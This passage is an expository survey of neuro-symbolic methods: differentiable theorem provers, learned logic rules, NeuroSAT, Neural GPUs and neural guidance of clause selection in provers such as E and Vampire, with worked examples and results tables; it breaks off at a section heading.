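A knowledge base is a list of facts such as fatherOf(Abe, Homer), usually with gaps, and the task is to judge whether a fact missing from the list is true. A symbolic program can do this by backward chaining, which starts from the statement to prove (the goal) and works back to known facts. Prolog, a programming language based on logic, uses this method. Suppose its knowledge base contains two facts and a rule:

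- F1: fatherOf(Abe, Homer)
- F2: parentOf(Homer, Bart)
- R: grandfatherOf(X, Y) if fatherOf(X, Z) and parentOf(Z, Y)

To prove grandfatherOf(Abe, Bart), Prolog takes these steps:

1. Compare the goal with every fact and with the conclusion of every rule. Only R matches, with Abe for X and Bart for Y.
2. Replace the goal with R's two conditions, fatherOf(Abe, Z) and parentOf(Z, Bart).
3. Match the first condition with F1, which makes Z Homer.
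4. Match the other condition, now parentOf(Homer, Bart), with F2. Nothing is left to prove.

If the question is grandpaOf(Abe, Bart), the proof fails at the first step, because Prolog treats "grandpaOf" and "grandfatherOf" as unrelated names.

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, kept the whole procedure except the comparison of names. Their neural theorem prover has a vector for every relation and every individual, and it scores the match between two names as

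similarity = e^(−distance)

where the distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. A name matches itself with a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the vectors move apart. Variables work as they do in Prolog, so X matches anything at no cost. The score of a proof is the score of its weakest match, and the score of a goal is the score of its best proof.

For the query grandpaOf(Abe, Bart), suppose that training has put grandpaOf at a distance of 0.2 from grandfatherOf, 0.9 from fatherOf and 1.1 from parentOf. The similarities are then 0.82, 0.41 and 0.33. Let fatherOf and parentOf be 0.5 apart (0.61), and let the three people all be at a distance of 1 from one another (0.37). The prover finds six proofs:

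| Proof | Weakest match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | Bart with Homer | 0.37 |
| F2 alone | grandpaOf with parentOf | 0.33 |
| R, then F1 and F2 | grandpaOf with grandfatherOf | 0.82 |
| R, then F1 twice | Homer with Abe | 0.37 |
| R, then F2 twice | Abe with Homer | 0.37 |
| R, then F2 and F1 | Abe with Homer | 0.37 |

The answer is 0.82, and it comes from the proof a person would give. The prover finds no other proofs because it doesn't allow a rule to appear twice in the same proof. This restriction prevents loops but also rules out longer chains.

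The training data are known facts, with a target score of 1, and false facts made by swapping in random individuals, with a target of 0. The prover hides each known fact while trying to prove it, because the fact could otherwise serve as its own proof. If grandpaOf(Abe, Bart) is true, training should raise its score of 0.82. Only the best proof affects the answer, and only the weakest match affects that proof's score, so the only change is that the vectors for grandpaOf and grandfatherOf move closer together. This works well once the right proof scores highest, but the vectors start out random, so at first the highest-scoring proof is random too. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore trained the same vectors at the same time on a simpler task, using ComplEx, an existing network that scores a fact directly from its three vectors.

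The prover can also learn rules if the designer supplies templates for them. A template might be r(X, Y) if s(X, Z) and t(Z, Y), where r, s and t are vectors that don't yet stand for any named relation. Training adjusts these vectors, and replacing each one with the nearest named relation then gives a readable rule. The rule's confidence is the lowest of the three similarities between the vectors and the relations that replace them.

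One test used a knowledge base of 244 countries with their neighbours, subregions and regions. The prover had to infer the region of each of 20 test countries in three versions of the task, each with fewer of the relevant facts than the last. The scores below measure how well each system ranks true locations above false ones, with a maximum of 100.

| Available evidence | ComplEx | Prover without ComplEx | A rule learned with ComplEx | Confidence |
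|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country's subregion | 99.4 | 90.8 | X is in Y if X is in Z and Z is in Y | 0.90 |
| Where its neighbours are | 88.0 | 87.4 | X is in Y if X borders Z and Z is in Y | 0.63 |
| Where its neighbours' neighbours are | 48.4 | 56.7 | X is in Y if X borders Z, Z borders W and W is in Y | 0.32 |

The rules are sensible, and the confidence falls as it should, since a country's neighbour may be in a different region. Without ComplEx, the prover's results had a spread of 12 to 18 points over ten runs. Trained together with ComplEx, it beat ComplEx on all three versions. Rocktäschel and Riedel reported that it did better on three of their four knowledge bases. It was clearly ahead on the countries data and on a set of medical terms, but the other two results are mixed. On facts about nations, for example, it ranked the right answer first less often than ComplEx (59 per cent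 against 62) but in the top three more often (89 against 84).

The near matches also make the prover slow. Prolog abandons a proof as soon as two names differ, whereas here every goal matches every fact to some degree. For a rule with two conditions and a knowledge base of 1,000 facts, each of the 1,000 ways to match the first condition leaves 1,000 ways to match the second. That makes a million proofs, and training learns from only one of them. Rocktäschel and Riedel reduced the work by keeping only the best few matches for the first condition, but left larger knowledge bases as an open problem. Rocktäschel's thesis, *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017), calls the prover "only a first proposal" and suggests training a model to pick promising rules instead of trying them all. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020)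 takes up this idea with a learned function that generates the rules to try for a given goal.

Another limit is that the prover can handle names and variables but not function terms such as f(a, g(b)), which leaves out algebra and most of mathematics.

### Learning the rules themselves

Inductive logic programming is the field that studies how to find rules from examples. A program receives background facts, along with positive and negative examples of a target relation, and has to find rules that yield all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Such programs need very few examples, but in the standard setting a single wrong label can make the intended rules impossible to find.

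Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, built a version that learns by backpropagation. They left the matching of names exact and made the choice of rules gradual instead. Their system works as follows:

1. A program lists every rule that fits a template. The template fixes how many extra variables a rule may have and whether it may use relations that are themselves defined by rules. Every rule has exactly two conditions and mentions no individuals by name.
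2. Two rules define each relation, so the system gives a weight to every possible pair and converts the weights into probabilities.
3. Starting from the background facts, it applies all the candidate pairs at once and works forwards to new facts. Each fact has a value between 0 and 1. The value of a conclusion is the product of the values of its two conditions, and if there are several ways to reach it, the largest product counts. The system then averages over the candidate pairs according to their probabilities.
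4. After a fixed number of such steps, it compares the values of the examples with their labels and adjusts the weights.

If parent(Abe, Homer) has the value 0.9 and parent(Homer, Bart) has 0.8, the correct rule for grandparents gives grandparent(Abe, Bart) a value of 0.72. If that rule belongs to a pair with probability 0.5 and no other pair yields the fact, the step contributes 0.36. Raising the weight of the correct pair brings that contribution closer to 1.

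In the grandparent task, the system received eight facts about who is whose father or mother, and seven examples of grandparents, with all other pairs as negative examples. One solution it found was:

- target(X, Y) if pred1(X, Z) and pred1(Z, Y)
- pred1(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
- pred1(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)

The template included one extra relation, pred1, with no preset meaning. During training it came to mean "parent", a concept that does not appear in the data. Hinton's family network was trained on 100 of its 104 questions and learned about 24 particular people, while these three rules hold for any family.

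Another task, based on the children's counting game Fizz-Buzz, required the system to recognize multiples of three. It saw only the numbers 0 to 6 and found a correct rule, that zero is a multiple of three and so is any number three greater than a multiple of three. An ordinary network that someone else had trained on the numbers from 100 to 1,024 failed on the numbers below 100. Evans and Grefenstette called their system "doomed to generalise" because its rules can't refer to individual objects, so it can't store individual cases.

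The system doesn't always find the rules. It was run 200 times on each of 20 tasks, starting from different random weights. It succeeded in every run on 11 tasks and in 96.5 per cent of runs on the grandparent task, but in only 10 per cent on the multiples of three. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a failed run usually fits its own training examples badly, so one can run the system many times and keep the run with the lowest training error.

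On clean data the gain over symbolic programs was small. Metagol, a leading one, solved 17 of the 20 tasks within 24 hours and got stuck in infinite loops on the other three. The gain was clearer on messy data. When Evans and Grefenstette deliberately mislabelled 10 per cent of the examples, the test error stayed at zero (to three decimal places) on four of six tasks and was only 0.005 on a fifth. They also connected the system to a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and it learned from pairs of images whether the left number was smaller than the right. It still performed well when training left out 70 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers, while an ordinary network got steadily worse as more pairs were left out. The ordinary network could learn that 2 is less than 3 and 3 is less than 4 without being able to infer that 2 is less than 4.

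This method uses a lot of memory. In one small example from the paper, the templates allow 8 candidates for the first rule and 58 for the second, which makes 464 pairs. By the paper's formula, the largest item in memory for this example is about 184,000 numbers with four individuals and about 178 million with forty. Evans and Grefenstette therefore tested only small problems and allowed relations between at most two things. Giving a weight to each rule instead of each pair would have saved memory, but that version got stuck on the harder tasks.

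Someone also has to write the templates, and Evans and Grefenstette called this the key weakness of such systems, including their own. A template that is too specific already contains most of the answer. They tried to avoid this by testing templates automatically, starting with the simplest, which required a large cluster of machines.

Such rules leave none of the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized, but only because the trained system is the kind of symbol system they thought was necessary.

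### NeuroSAT and the single bit

The next design has no rules in it, learned or given. It was built for propositional satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for a formula's variables that make the formula true. SAT solvers have many practical uses, such as planning and verifying hardware. They take the formula as a list of clauses, each joining alternatives with "or", and every clause has to be true. For example, making b true satisfies both "a or b" and "not-a or b".

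Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, represented such a problem as a graph. It has a node for every clause and a node for every literal, meaning a variable or its negation. Each literal has a link to the clauses that contain it and a link to its own negation. Every node holds a vector of 128 numbers. All literals start with the same vector, and so do all clauses. The network, NeuroSAT, then runs in rounds:

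1. Each clause adds up messages from its literals and updates its vector.
2. Each literal adds up messages from its clauses, combines them with the vector of its negation, and updates its own vector.

The network uses one set of weights to compute messages and updates for all literals and another for all clauses, so once trained it can run on a problem of any size. Renaming variables, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout the problem, doesn't change the output. After the last round, the network computes a score for each literal, and the average score is its estimate of whether the problem has a solution.

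During training, the network received one bit per problem, indicating whether it was satisfiable. Selsam and colleagues designed the problems so that surface statistics would not reveal the answer. Their generator added random clauses until MiniSat, a conventional solver, found the problem unsatisfiable. Negating one literal in the last clause made it satisfiable again. The training data included both versions, which at 40 variables differ in one literal out of about a thousand. An LSTM could not get above 50 per cent accuracy even on its training data.

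NeuroSAT was trained on millions of problems with 10 to 40 variables, using 26 rounds for each. It was right on 85 per cent of new problems with 40 variables. Its accuracy was 96 per cent on the unsatisfiable ones and 73 per cent on the satisfiable ones. For several rounds, nearly all the literals' scores lean weakly towards "unsatisfiable". On many satisfiable problems, they then all swing within a few rounds to a very confident "satisfiable". This almost never happens on unsatisfiable problems, which is why the network is more accurate on those. Selsam and colleagues concluded that it searches for a solution and answers "satisfiable" only when it has found one.

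They tested this by extracting solutions from the literals' vectors, which form two clusters after the swing. They made the literals in one cluster true and those in the other false, then tried the reverse. This gave a correct solution for 70 per cent of the satisfiable problems, nearly all of the 73 per cent that the network had recognized as satisfiable. The training examples included no solutions, and anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the clauses.

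NeuroSAT can also run for more rounds than it did in training. On satisfiable problems with 200 variables, it solved under 10 per cent in 26 rounds but 25 per cent in four times as many. Selsam and colleagues then turned four kinds of puzzle about small graphs, such as colouring the nodes so that no two neighbours match, into SAT problems. NeuroSAT solved 85 per cent of the 4,888 satisfiable ones in 512 rounds, although it had trained only on random clauses. Survey propagation, a hand-designed algorithm that also passes messages, solved none of them on its own. The PossibleWorldNet of Evans and colleagues also looked for a decisive assignment, but it drew its candidates at random, which works only on small problems.

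NeuroSAT can't show that a problem has no solution and just keeps searching. When Selsam and colleagues retrained the same design on data in which every unsatisfiable problem contained one of three small contradictions, it learned to spot those with 100 per cent accuracy, but they thought it had probably memorized the three patterns. NeuroSAT also can't compete with ordinary solvers, which handle some practical problems with millions of variables. The researchers saw "no obvious path" to beating those solvers, and said their main aim was to answer a scientific question, how far networks can learn precise logical reasoning. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) removes the need for labels, which are hard to obtain for difficult problems. Its network proposes values for the variables at every step, measures how well they satisfy the clauses, and uses the result to update its state.

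### The Neural GPU

Multiplying two numbers by the school method takes about four times as much work when they are twice as long, but an LSTM does a fixed amount of work per digit, so its total work only doubles. The Neural GPU, introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015), was designed to do more work per symbol on longer inputs. It writes the whole input into one column of a grid of vectors, and at each step it updates every cell from the cells around it, using the same weights everywhere. The grid grows in proportion to the input, and the network takes one step per input symbol, so the total work grows with the square of the input's length.

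A cellular automaton, a grid whose cells update by a fixed local rule, can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n. Kaiser and Sutskever therefore had reason to think that their network could represent a correct procedure, though this did not show that training would find it.

They trained on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, with a schedule modelled on the mixed one that Zaremba and Sutskever had used to train networks to run programs. The table gives the percentage of test problems answered with every bit correct. The stack network is a recurrent network with an added memory that works like a pile of cards.

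| Task and length | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100 | not tested | 0 |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100 | not tested | 0 |

The Neural GPU had about 30,000 weights, compared with 200,000 for the LSTM. It also needed little data. The full training set had about 200,000 examples, and some networks learned to add 200-bit numbers from only 2,000 examples, though 2,000 were never enough for multiplication.

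The perfect scores come from the best of 729 training runs with different settings and random starting weights. Many runs produced networks that worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few of the 729 made no errors at 2,000 bits. Long multiplication in decimal didn't work at all.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, got decimal multiplication to work with larger networks that learned to multiply in base 2, then base 4 and finally base 10. But they found that networks with nearly perfect scores on long random numbers failed on certain unusual ones. One network multiplied 2 by 2 correctly but failed when 99 zeros preceded each 2. With such zeros in front, one network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits.

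Long carries were harder to solve. In 999,999 + 1, the carry has to travel through six digits. In a random decimal sum, a carry has a one in ten chance of passing through each further digit, so the chance of it passing through six is roughly one in a million, and a test on random numbers will hardly ever include such a case. Most networks trained on decimal addition became unreliable when a carry ran past about six digits. In binary the limit was about 20 bits, and even a random 2,000-bit sum contains a longer carry well under 1 per cent of the time. Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the length of the training numbers, so a network that could carry through 20 digits still failed at 30.

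Price and colleagues then trained the same decimal addition network from 1,121 different random starts. For 94 per cent of the networks, the error rate passed 50 per cent when the carry reached 7 to 9 digits. Another 5.5 per cent stayed below that rate until the carry reached at least 33 digits, and the best did so until 112. From this trend they estimated that finding a network that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts. Averaging the outputs of several networks fixed the errors with zeros but not the errors with carries.

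Later work improved the training. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) reports that Freivalds and Liepins got a Neural GPU to learn decimal multiplication end to end in 2018.

### The case for and against built-in structure

Evans and Grefenstette's system can express only general rules. A training run that fits its examples may produce the wrong general rule, but it can't produce a list of cases or a rule that stops working at seven digits. The Neural GPU can express a correct procedure for addition, but it can also express many faulty ones that agree with the correct one on almost every random sum, and training usually ends with one of those. So whether a design's structure excludes wrong solutions matters more than how much structure it has.

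Building the steps of inference into a network requires the designer to know a lot about the right answer in advance. A rule template with two conditions and one extra relation suits the grandparent relation but would be useless for integrals. The designer must also specify the shape of the neural theorem prover's rules. NeuroSAT and the Neural GPU need only a suitable graph or grid and a number of steps that can grow, but they give weaker guarantees. Being able to increase the number of steps is still very useful, because a standard transformer applies the same number of layers for each symbol it writes, however hard the question is. Today's language models get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps as text.

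Ordinary programs already did the jobs of all four systems, mostly better. MiniSat supplied the labels for NeuroSAT's training, and any computer can add. The small amounts of training data are also less impressive because the tasks were small. Seven examples are enough to learn the grandparent relation, but nobody has shown that even seven thousand would be enough for calculus. The practical case for these hybrids is that they can handle inputs a symbolic program can't, such as a relation with two names, a wrong label or a handwritten digit. Evans and Grefenstette's results are good evidence for this, though on a very small scale.

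Work in this tradition, now usually called neuro-symbolic, is still trying to remove the limits that Evans and Grefenstette described in 2017. *ANDRE* (2026) presents a system that also learns logical rules from positive and negative examples by backpropagation, but without templates. For each relation, the system learns whether to include it in a rule's conditions, leave it out or include its negation, which the 2017 system's rules could not contain. Extra terms in the training error push these graded choices towards definite ones, so that a valid rule can be read off at the end. The paper claims that the method scales to large knowledge bases and still works when some labels are wrong. If that holds up, it removes the 2017 system's two main limitations, its memory use and its need for hand-written templates. The system still only looks for rules that connect known relations, a much narrower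 task than a general-purpose network can attempt.

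## Training a network to guide a theorem prover's search

NeuroSAT and the Neural GPU had to carry out the whole procedure themselves. A more modest approach leaves inference to an ordinary theorem prover and trains a network only to suggest what to try next. The prover still derives every step, so a bad network can only waste time.

This guarantee depends on the prover's code being correct. According to Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, the organizers of the annual world championship for provers test each entry on statements that are not theorems. If a program reports that it has proved one, its developers must repair or withdraw it.

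### Why the search explodes

Suppose a prover is given that a is a number, and that whenever x is a number, so are f(x) and g(x). It can derive two new facts in one step, four more in two steps and eight more in three. A prover that works forwards and processes the oldest facts first may have to derive about two million facts to reach a statement 20 steps away, although the proof uses only 20 of them. Real problems are worse, because they start from many facts and most rules combine two facts. Goller called this explosive growth of the search with proof length the central problem of automated deduction.

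Most leading provers organize their search in the same way. They work with clauses, as SAT solvers do, and proceed as follows:

1. Add the negation of the statement to be proved to the known facts, and turn everything into clauses. All of them start out as unprocessed.
2. Pick one unprocessed clause.
3. Derive everything that follows from combining it with the processed clauses, and add the results to the unprocessed ones.
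4. Mark the picked clause as processed and return to step 2.

The search ends when the prover derives a contradiction, which proves the original statement. *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness* (2026) says that the choice in step 2, called clause selection, is generally considered the most important one in such provers. Provers usually choose a clause by its size, measured in symbols, and its age. Short clauses are preferred because a contradiction is a clause with no alternatives left. But a prover that always picked the shortest clause might never reach a long one it needs, so most provers also pick the oldest clause every so often.

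People worked out these rules by trial and error. Stephan Schulz, who develops the prover E, called better search heuristics the greatest source of progress in the field over 30 years. But he added in *We know (nearly) nothing! But can we learn?* (Schulz, 2017) that researchers still knew very little about proof search and had mostly failed to find good ways of identifying relevant clauses. That makes clause selection an obvious job for a network that learns from examples.

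A network can also help before the search starts, by choosing which known facts to give the prover. Some provers build one proof attempt at a time instead of collecting clauses, and back up when they get stuck. In these provers, a network can choose which option to try first at each branch. Researchers began by guiding provers of this kind.

### Ordering the choices at a branch

Suppose a proof search has ten successive branches with three options each, giving 59,049 possible paths. If a network could reliably identify the worst option at each branch, the prover could first search the 1,024 paths that avoid those options.

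Soon after backpropagation became popular, Ertel, Schumann and Suttner in Munich trained a network to guide a theorem prover's search. In *Learning Heuristics for a Theorem Prover using Back Propagation* (1989), they connected the network to a prover for propositional logic. They pointed out that no theory could determine in general which search strategy was best for a given formula.

By 1990 Suttner and Ertel were training a network on earlier proofs to estimate the relative chance that each option at a branch would lead to a shortest proof. Trying the options in order of these estimates reduced the search effort of a fast prover. The idea resembles the evaluation functions of game-playing programs, and the group's papers cite Arthur Samuel's work on checkers.

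The network had a fixed number of inputs, so it could not directly read formulas, which vary in size. *Representing heuristic-relevant information for an automated theorem prover* (Suttner, 1990) instead uses a list of hand-designed features as input. The network could learn how much each feature mattered but could not discover new ones.

The field stayed small. In *Neural Network Controlled Theorem Proving*, a post on the discussion network Usenet, Newnham (1993) asked for research on the subject beyond the two or three papers by Ertel and Suttner. The replies turned up seven works, five of them by Suttner, Ertel, Goller and their colleagues. Newnham knew of no research in progress, though Goller and Ertel planned to resume their work once they had funding.

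### Goller's one good path

Goller did resume, and replaced the hand-made features with a recursive network, which reads a formula of any size through its tree. The prover was Setheo, and the problems came from group theory, the study of operations that have an identity element e and an inverse a⁻¹ for every element a. Each problem asks for a proof that two expressions are equal, as in

b⁻¹ · ((e · a)⁻¹ · a)⁻¹ = (a⁻¹ · (a · b))⁻¹

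Both sides simplify to b⁻¹. A person would see this quickly, but Setheo had no special method for equations. It had to reason from axioms about equality, and these allow a huge number of useless steps.

Goller took the training examples from searches that had found at least one proof. Each path's rating was the score of its lowest-scoring state, and the training error was zero as long as one path to a proof had a higher rating than every dead end.

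For example, suppose a search contains two proofs, one whose states score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 and another whose states score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, along with a dead end whose states score 0.9 and 0.5. Each path is rated by its lowest score, so the proofs rate 0.2 and 0.6 and the dead end rates 0.5. The error is zero because the prover will follow the second proof before the dead end. With an ordinary error measure, training would keep pushing the 0.2 higher, although the prover doesn't need that proof. Goller had noticed that good hand-made heuristics also favour certain kinds of proof and give up on others, and wanted the network to be free to learn which proofs to favour.

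This error is either 0 or 1, so backpropagation can't use it directly. Goller replaced the minimum with a smooth approximation:

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/k) ln( (1/n) Σ e^(−k xᵢ) )

For the scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, this gives 0.67 when k is 10 and 0.61 when k is 100, approaching the true minimum of 0.6 as k grows. A similar formula replaces the maximum. Every state on a path has some influence on the result, so training can adjust all of them at once. By contrast, training in Rocktäschel and Riedel's later neural prover adjusted only the weakest match in the best proof.

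Goller trained several networks on 300 fairly easy problems, then tested them on 19 that standard Setheo could not solve within 80 seconds. With the best network, Setheo solved 17 of the 19, in 2.9 seconds on average. E-Setheo, a version that had won the 1996 world championship and used special methods for equations, also solved 17, but took 5.5 seconds on average.

Learning from easy problems therefore helped with hard ones, and the results matched those experts had achieved by adding equation handling by hand. But the unguided prover had failed on all 19 test problems, so the result does not show whether the network would have made Setheo fail on problems it could already solve. Goller also conceded that experts regard problems of this kind as trivial, and wanted to try a more realistic subject next.

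### Choosing the facts beforehand

Realistic problems became available once people had written large libraries of formal mathematics. *DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) used one of the largest, the Mizar Mathematical Library, in a version with 57,917 theorems and lemmas. A proof of a new theorem may cite any earlier one, but a prover that starts with tens of thousands of facts derives too many consequences to search effectively. Premise selection reduces the number of facts before the search begins.

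Existing systems chose facts for a proof using simple learning methods and hand-made features. The strongest competing method in the *DeepMath* experiments was a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the theorems most similar to the new one and suggests the facts used in their proofs. It measures similarity by features such as shared symbols and subterms.

Alemi and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probability that a fact would be useful in proving a theorem. One part turns the theorem into a vector, another does the same for the fact, and a small network compares the two. They got the best results from convolutional networks, which slide the same small set of weights along a sequence. The prover needs a score for every earlier fact, but the network can compute each fact's vector once and reuse it for every theorem.

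Mizar statements range from 5 to 84,299 characters in length, and 60 per cent of the words in them occur fewer than ten times, so a network has little chance to learn what those words mean. Alemi and colleagues addressed this in two stages. They first trained a network that takes single characters as input. They then trained a second network that takes whole words, and represented each defined word by the vector that the first network had computed for the statement defining it. A rare word therefore started with a useful vector even if it hardly ever appeared in the second network's training data.

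The useless facts in the training data also had to be chosen with care, because most randomly chosen facts are obviously irrelevant and a network learns little from them. A separate process kept looking for useless facts that the current network rated above a useful one, and these made up about a quarter of the training data. This doubled the number of theorems that the prover E could prove from the 16 highest-rated facts.

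The test used about 2,700 theorems that some automatic prover had already proved. E tried the 16 highest-rated facts, then 32, and so on up to 1,024, with about 90 seconds for each attempt. The table gives the cumulative percentage of theorems E had proved after trying each number of facts.

| Highest-rated facts | Nearest neighbours | Best single network | Average of two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
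| 16 | 24.6 | 26.8 | 30.5 |
| 64 | 51.0 | 50.4 | 53.6 |
| 256 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| 1,024 | 65.1 | 66.4 | 67.9 |

The best single network proved only 36 more theorems than the hand-made method, and at 64 facts it was slightly behind. The two methods succeed on different theorems, which is the more useful finding. Together they proved 74.3 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent for the two networks together. Two of the networks also led to proofs of 823 theorems that no automatic system had proved before.

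### Choosing the next clause

Premise selection happens once per theorem, so a slow network does little harm there, but clause selection happens throughout the search. In *Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (2017), Loos, Irving and colleagues put networks like those of *DeepMath* inside the prover E to see whether they could help with clause selection too.

Loos and colleagues started with 91,877 automatically found proofs of 32,521 Mizar theorems and held back a tenth of the theorems, with all their proofs, for testing. The network receives the negated theorem and one clause, and estimates the probability that the proof will use that clause. Ideally the estimate would also depend on the clauses already processed, but the researchers left these out to save time.

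They compared three kinds of network for reading a clause. The recursive networks, which follow the formula's tree, got 77 to 78 per cent right on a test in which half the clauses had been useful. Simple convolutional networks got about 80 per cent. WaveNet, a much deeper design that DeepMind had developed for generating sound, did best with 81.5 per cent. Following the tree gave no advantage here, although it had clearly helped in the entailment experiments of Evans and colleagues.

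Even a network that scores 90 per cent on such a test can select mostly useless clauses in a real search, because useful clauses are rare. *DeepReasoning Poster* describes another network for E that correctly classified 92.6 per cent of useful clauses and 89.2 per cent of useless ones. If 10 of 10,000 waiting clauses are useful, a network with these rates will select about 9 of them, along with about 1,080 useless ones. Such a network can still help by ranking the useful clauses near the top, but E found only one of 25 new proofs with the network in the poster.

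### Accuracy against speed

Speed is the larger obstacle. E could carry out several hundred inference steps in the time the networks of Loos and colleagues took to evaluate one clause. Every new clause needs a score before the prover can rank it, so the network has to evaluate the thousands of clauses that the prover never picks as well as the few that it does.

The example below compares a crude rule, such as picking the shortest clause, with a network that chooses a hundred times better. The numbers are invented, but the ratio of the time for one prover inference to the time for one network evaluation is realistic for 2017.

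| | Crude rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses picked before the proof is complete | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| New clauses after each pick | 25 | 25 |
| Time to derive and score each new clause | 0.004 ms | 1.004 ms |
| Total time | 10 seconds | 25 seconds |

The network loses even though it makes far better choices. If it took 0.1 milliseconds per clause, it would finish in 2.6 seconds and win easily.

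Loos and colleagues found the same thing in practice. They tried to prove the 25,361 Mizar theorems that had no automatic proof, after a *DeepMath* network had chosen the facts. E proved 458 of them with its own heuristic but only 383 when it alternated between its own choices and the network's. (Premise selection mattered much more than either. Without it, E proved 145 and 137.)

The remedy was to split the search into two phases. For the first 20 minutes, E alternated between the network's choices and its own. For the last 10 minutes, it used only its own fast heuristic, starting from the clauses it had already processed. The idea was that the network might find all the essential clauses but be too slow to finish the proof, while the fast heuristic could finish from those clauses but would search in the wrong places if it started from the beginning.

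The networks clearly helped under this schedule. In the table, the easy theorems are the held-out ones that already had automatic proofs. The last column counts the hard theorems that E proved with either of two premise-selection networks.

| Heuristic in the first phase | Accuracy on clauses | Easy theorems proved | Hard theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| E's own | – | 96.6% | 674 |
| WaveNet, large | 81.5% | 97.2% | 997 |
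| Convolutional network | 80.3% | 97.1% | 1,101 |
| Convolutional network, extra training examples | 78.7% | 97.3% | 1,057 |

The convolutional network proved 63 per cent more hard theorems than E did alone. It also proved more than the WaveNet, which judged clauses more accurately but took longer on each one. Across all the methods they tried, Loos and colleagues proved 1,866 of the hard theorems, raising the share of the library with an automatic proof from 56 to 59 per cent.

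The guided searches had 30 minutes per attempt and switched heuristics halfway, while the earlier attempts on these theorems had 15 minutes. Some of the new proofs could therefore have come from the extra time or the switch. Loos and colleagues tested this by giving E more time and by switching between two of its built-in heuristics, and neither made much difference. But they ran these tests on the easy theorems, where E already proved over 96 per cent and had almost no room to improve. The comparison with E's own heuristic on the hard theorems is better evidence that the network helped.

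### A network that doesn't reread the clause

Loos and colleagues expected special hardware to solve the speed problem. Another solution is to reduce the computation the network does per clause. Most of a new clause comes from older clauses that the network has already processed, so processing it from scratch repeats a lot of computation.

Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, used this observation in a network for Vampire, the strongest prover of recent years. The network works as follows:

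1. Before the search, a graph network reads the whole problem once and computes a vector for each starting clause and each symbol.
2. When Vampire derives a new clause, a small recursive network computes a vector for it from the vectors of its parent clauses and the rule that produced it.
3. Another recursive network computes a vector for the terms in the clause from the vectors of their parts. Vampire stores each distinct term only once, so the network also has to process it only once.
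4. A last small network turns these two vectors, along with simple facts such as the clause's age and length, into a score.

Goller's recursive network followed the tree of a formula. Suda's network also follows the history of the derivation, so it can learn, for example, that a rule rarely produces anything useful in some kinds of problem. It has about 250,000 weights.

Training alternates between searching and learning. The first round uses Vampire's ordinary heuristic, because an untrained network would guide the search poorly. Vampire tries to solve the training problems and records, at each selection, which clauses were waiting and which of them ended up in the proof. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that the clauses that ended up in the proof score better than the others waiting at the same time. The improved network guides the next round, in which Vampire solves more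 problems and so produces more training data.

Suda tested this on the TPTP library, the standard collection of problems for provers. The guided prover solved 20 per cent more of the unseen problems than the same version of Vampire with its ordinary clause selection. The guided prover relied on the network alone to choose clauses and had no second phase to fall back on.

### How far the guidance carries over

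Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, trained the same design on four collections of problems. Three of the collections come from proof assistants, programs in which people write formal proofs and can ask an automatic prover to fill in steps. Vampire had about 12 seconds per problem, since people writing a proof don't want to wait long.

| Collection | Problems tested | Solved by default | Solved with network | Gain |
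|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP (same problems as in training) | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| Coq | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93.5% |

The last three rows are more convincing because their problems were not used in training. The Coq problems came from different software packages from the training data, so the training data could not include closely related lemmas. The Mizar problems were easier than those of *DeepMath* in one respect, because each came with only the facts that its human proof needed.

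The networks did not learn to search well in general. As each network got better at the collection it was trained on, it got worse at the others, until Vampire did better on those without a network. The one exception was the TPTP network, which helped on Mizar problems. But TPTP contains 1,840 problems taken from Mizar, and when Chvalovský and colleagues removed them and trained again, the advantage disappeared.

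The researchers suspect that the networks learned mainly to cope with the way each collection writes its problems. Mizar and Isabelle, for instance, encode type information in logic differently, so the graph network receives very different graphs. This is plausible, but a detailed look at individual problems did not confirm it or any other single cause.

Training one network on all four collections took 17 days and largely solved the practical problem. On each collection, it solved between 95 and 101 per cent as many problems as the network trained on that collection alone. It therefore had enough capacity to handle all four, but this is no evidence that it would handle a fifth.

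Modern provers forbid many inferences that theorists have proved unnecessary, which keeps the search small. When Chvalovský and colleagues switched off Vampire's restrictions on the order of inferences, its score on TPTP fell from 55.3 to 40.4 per cent. With a network trained for this weaker version, the score rose to 61.3 per cent, above that of the ordinary version without a network. The ordinary version with its own network scored highest, at 70.3 per cent, so the restrictions still helped when a network guided the search.

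### Against a portfolio of strategies

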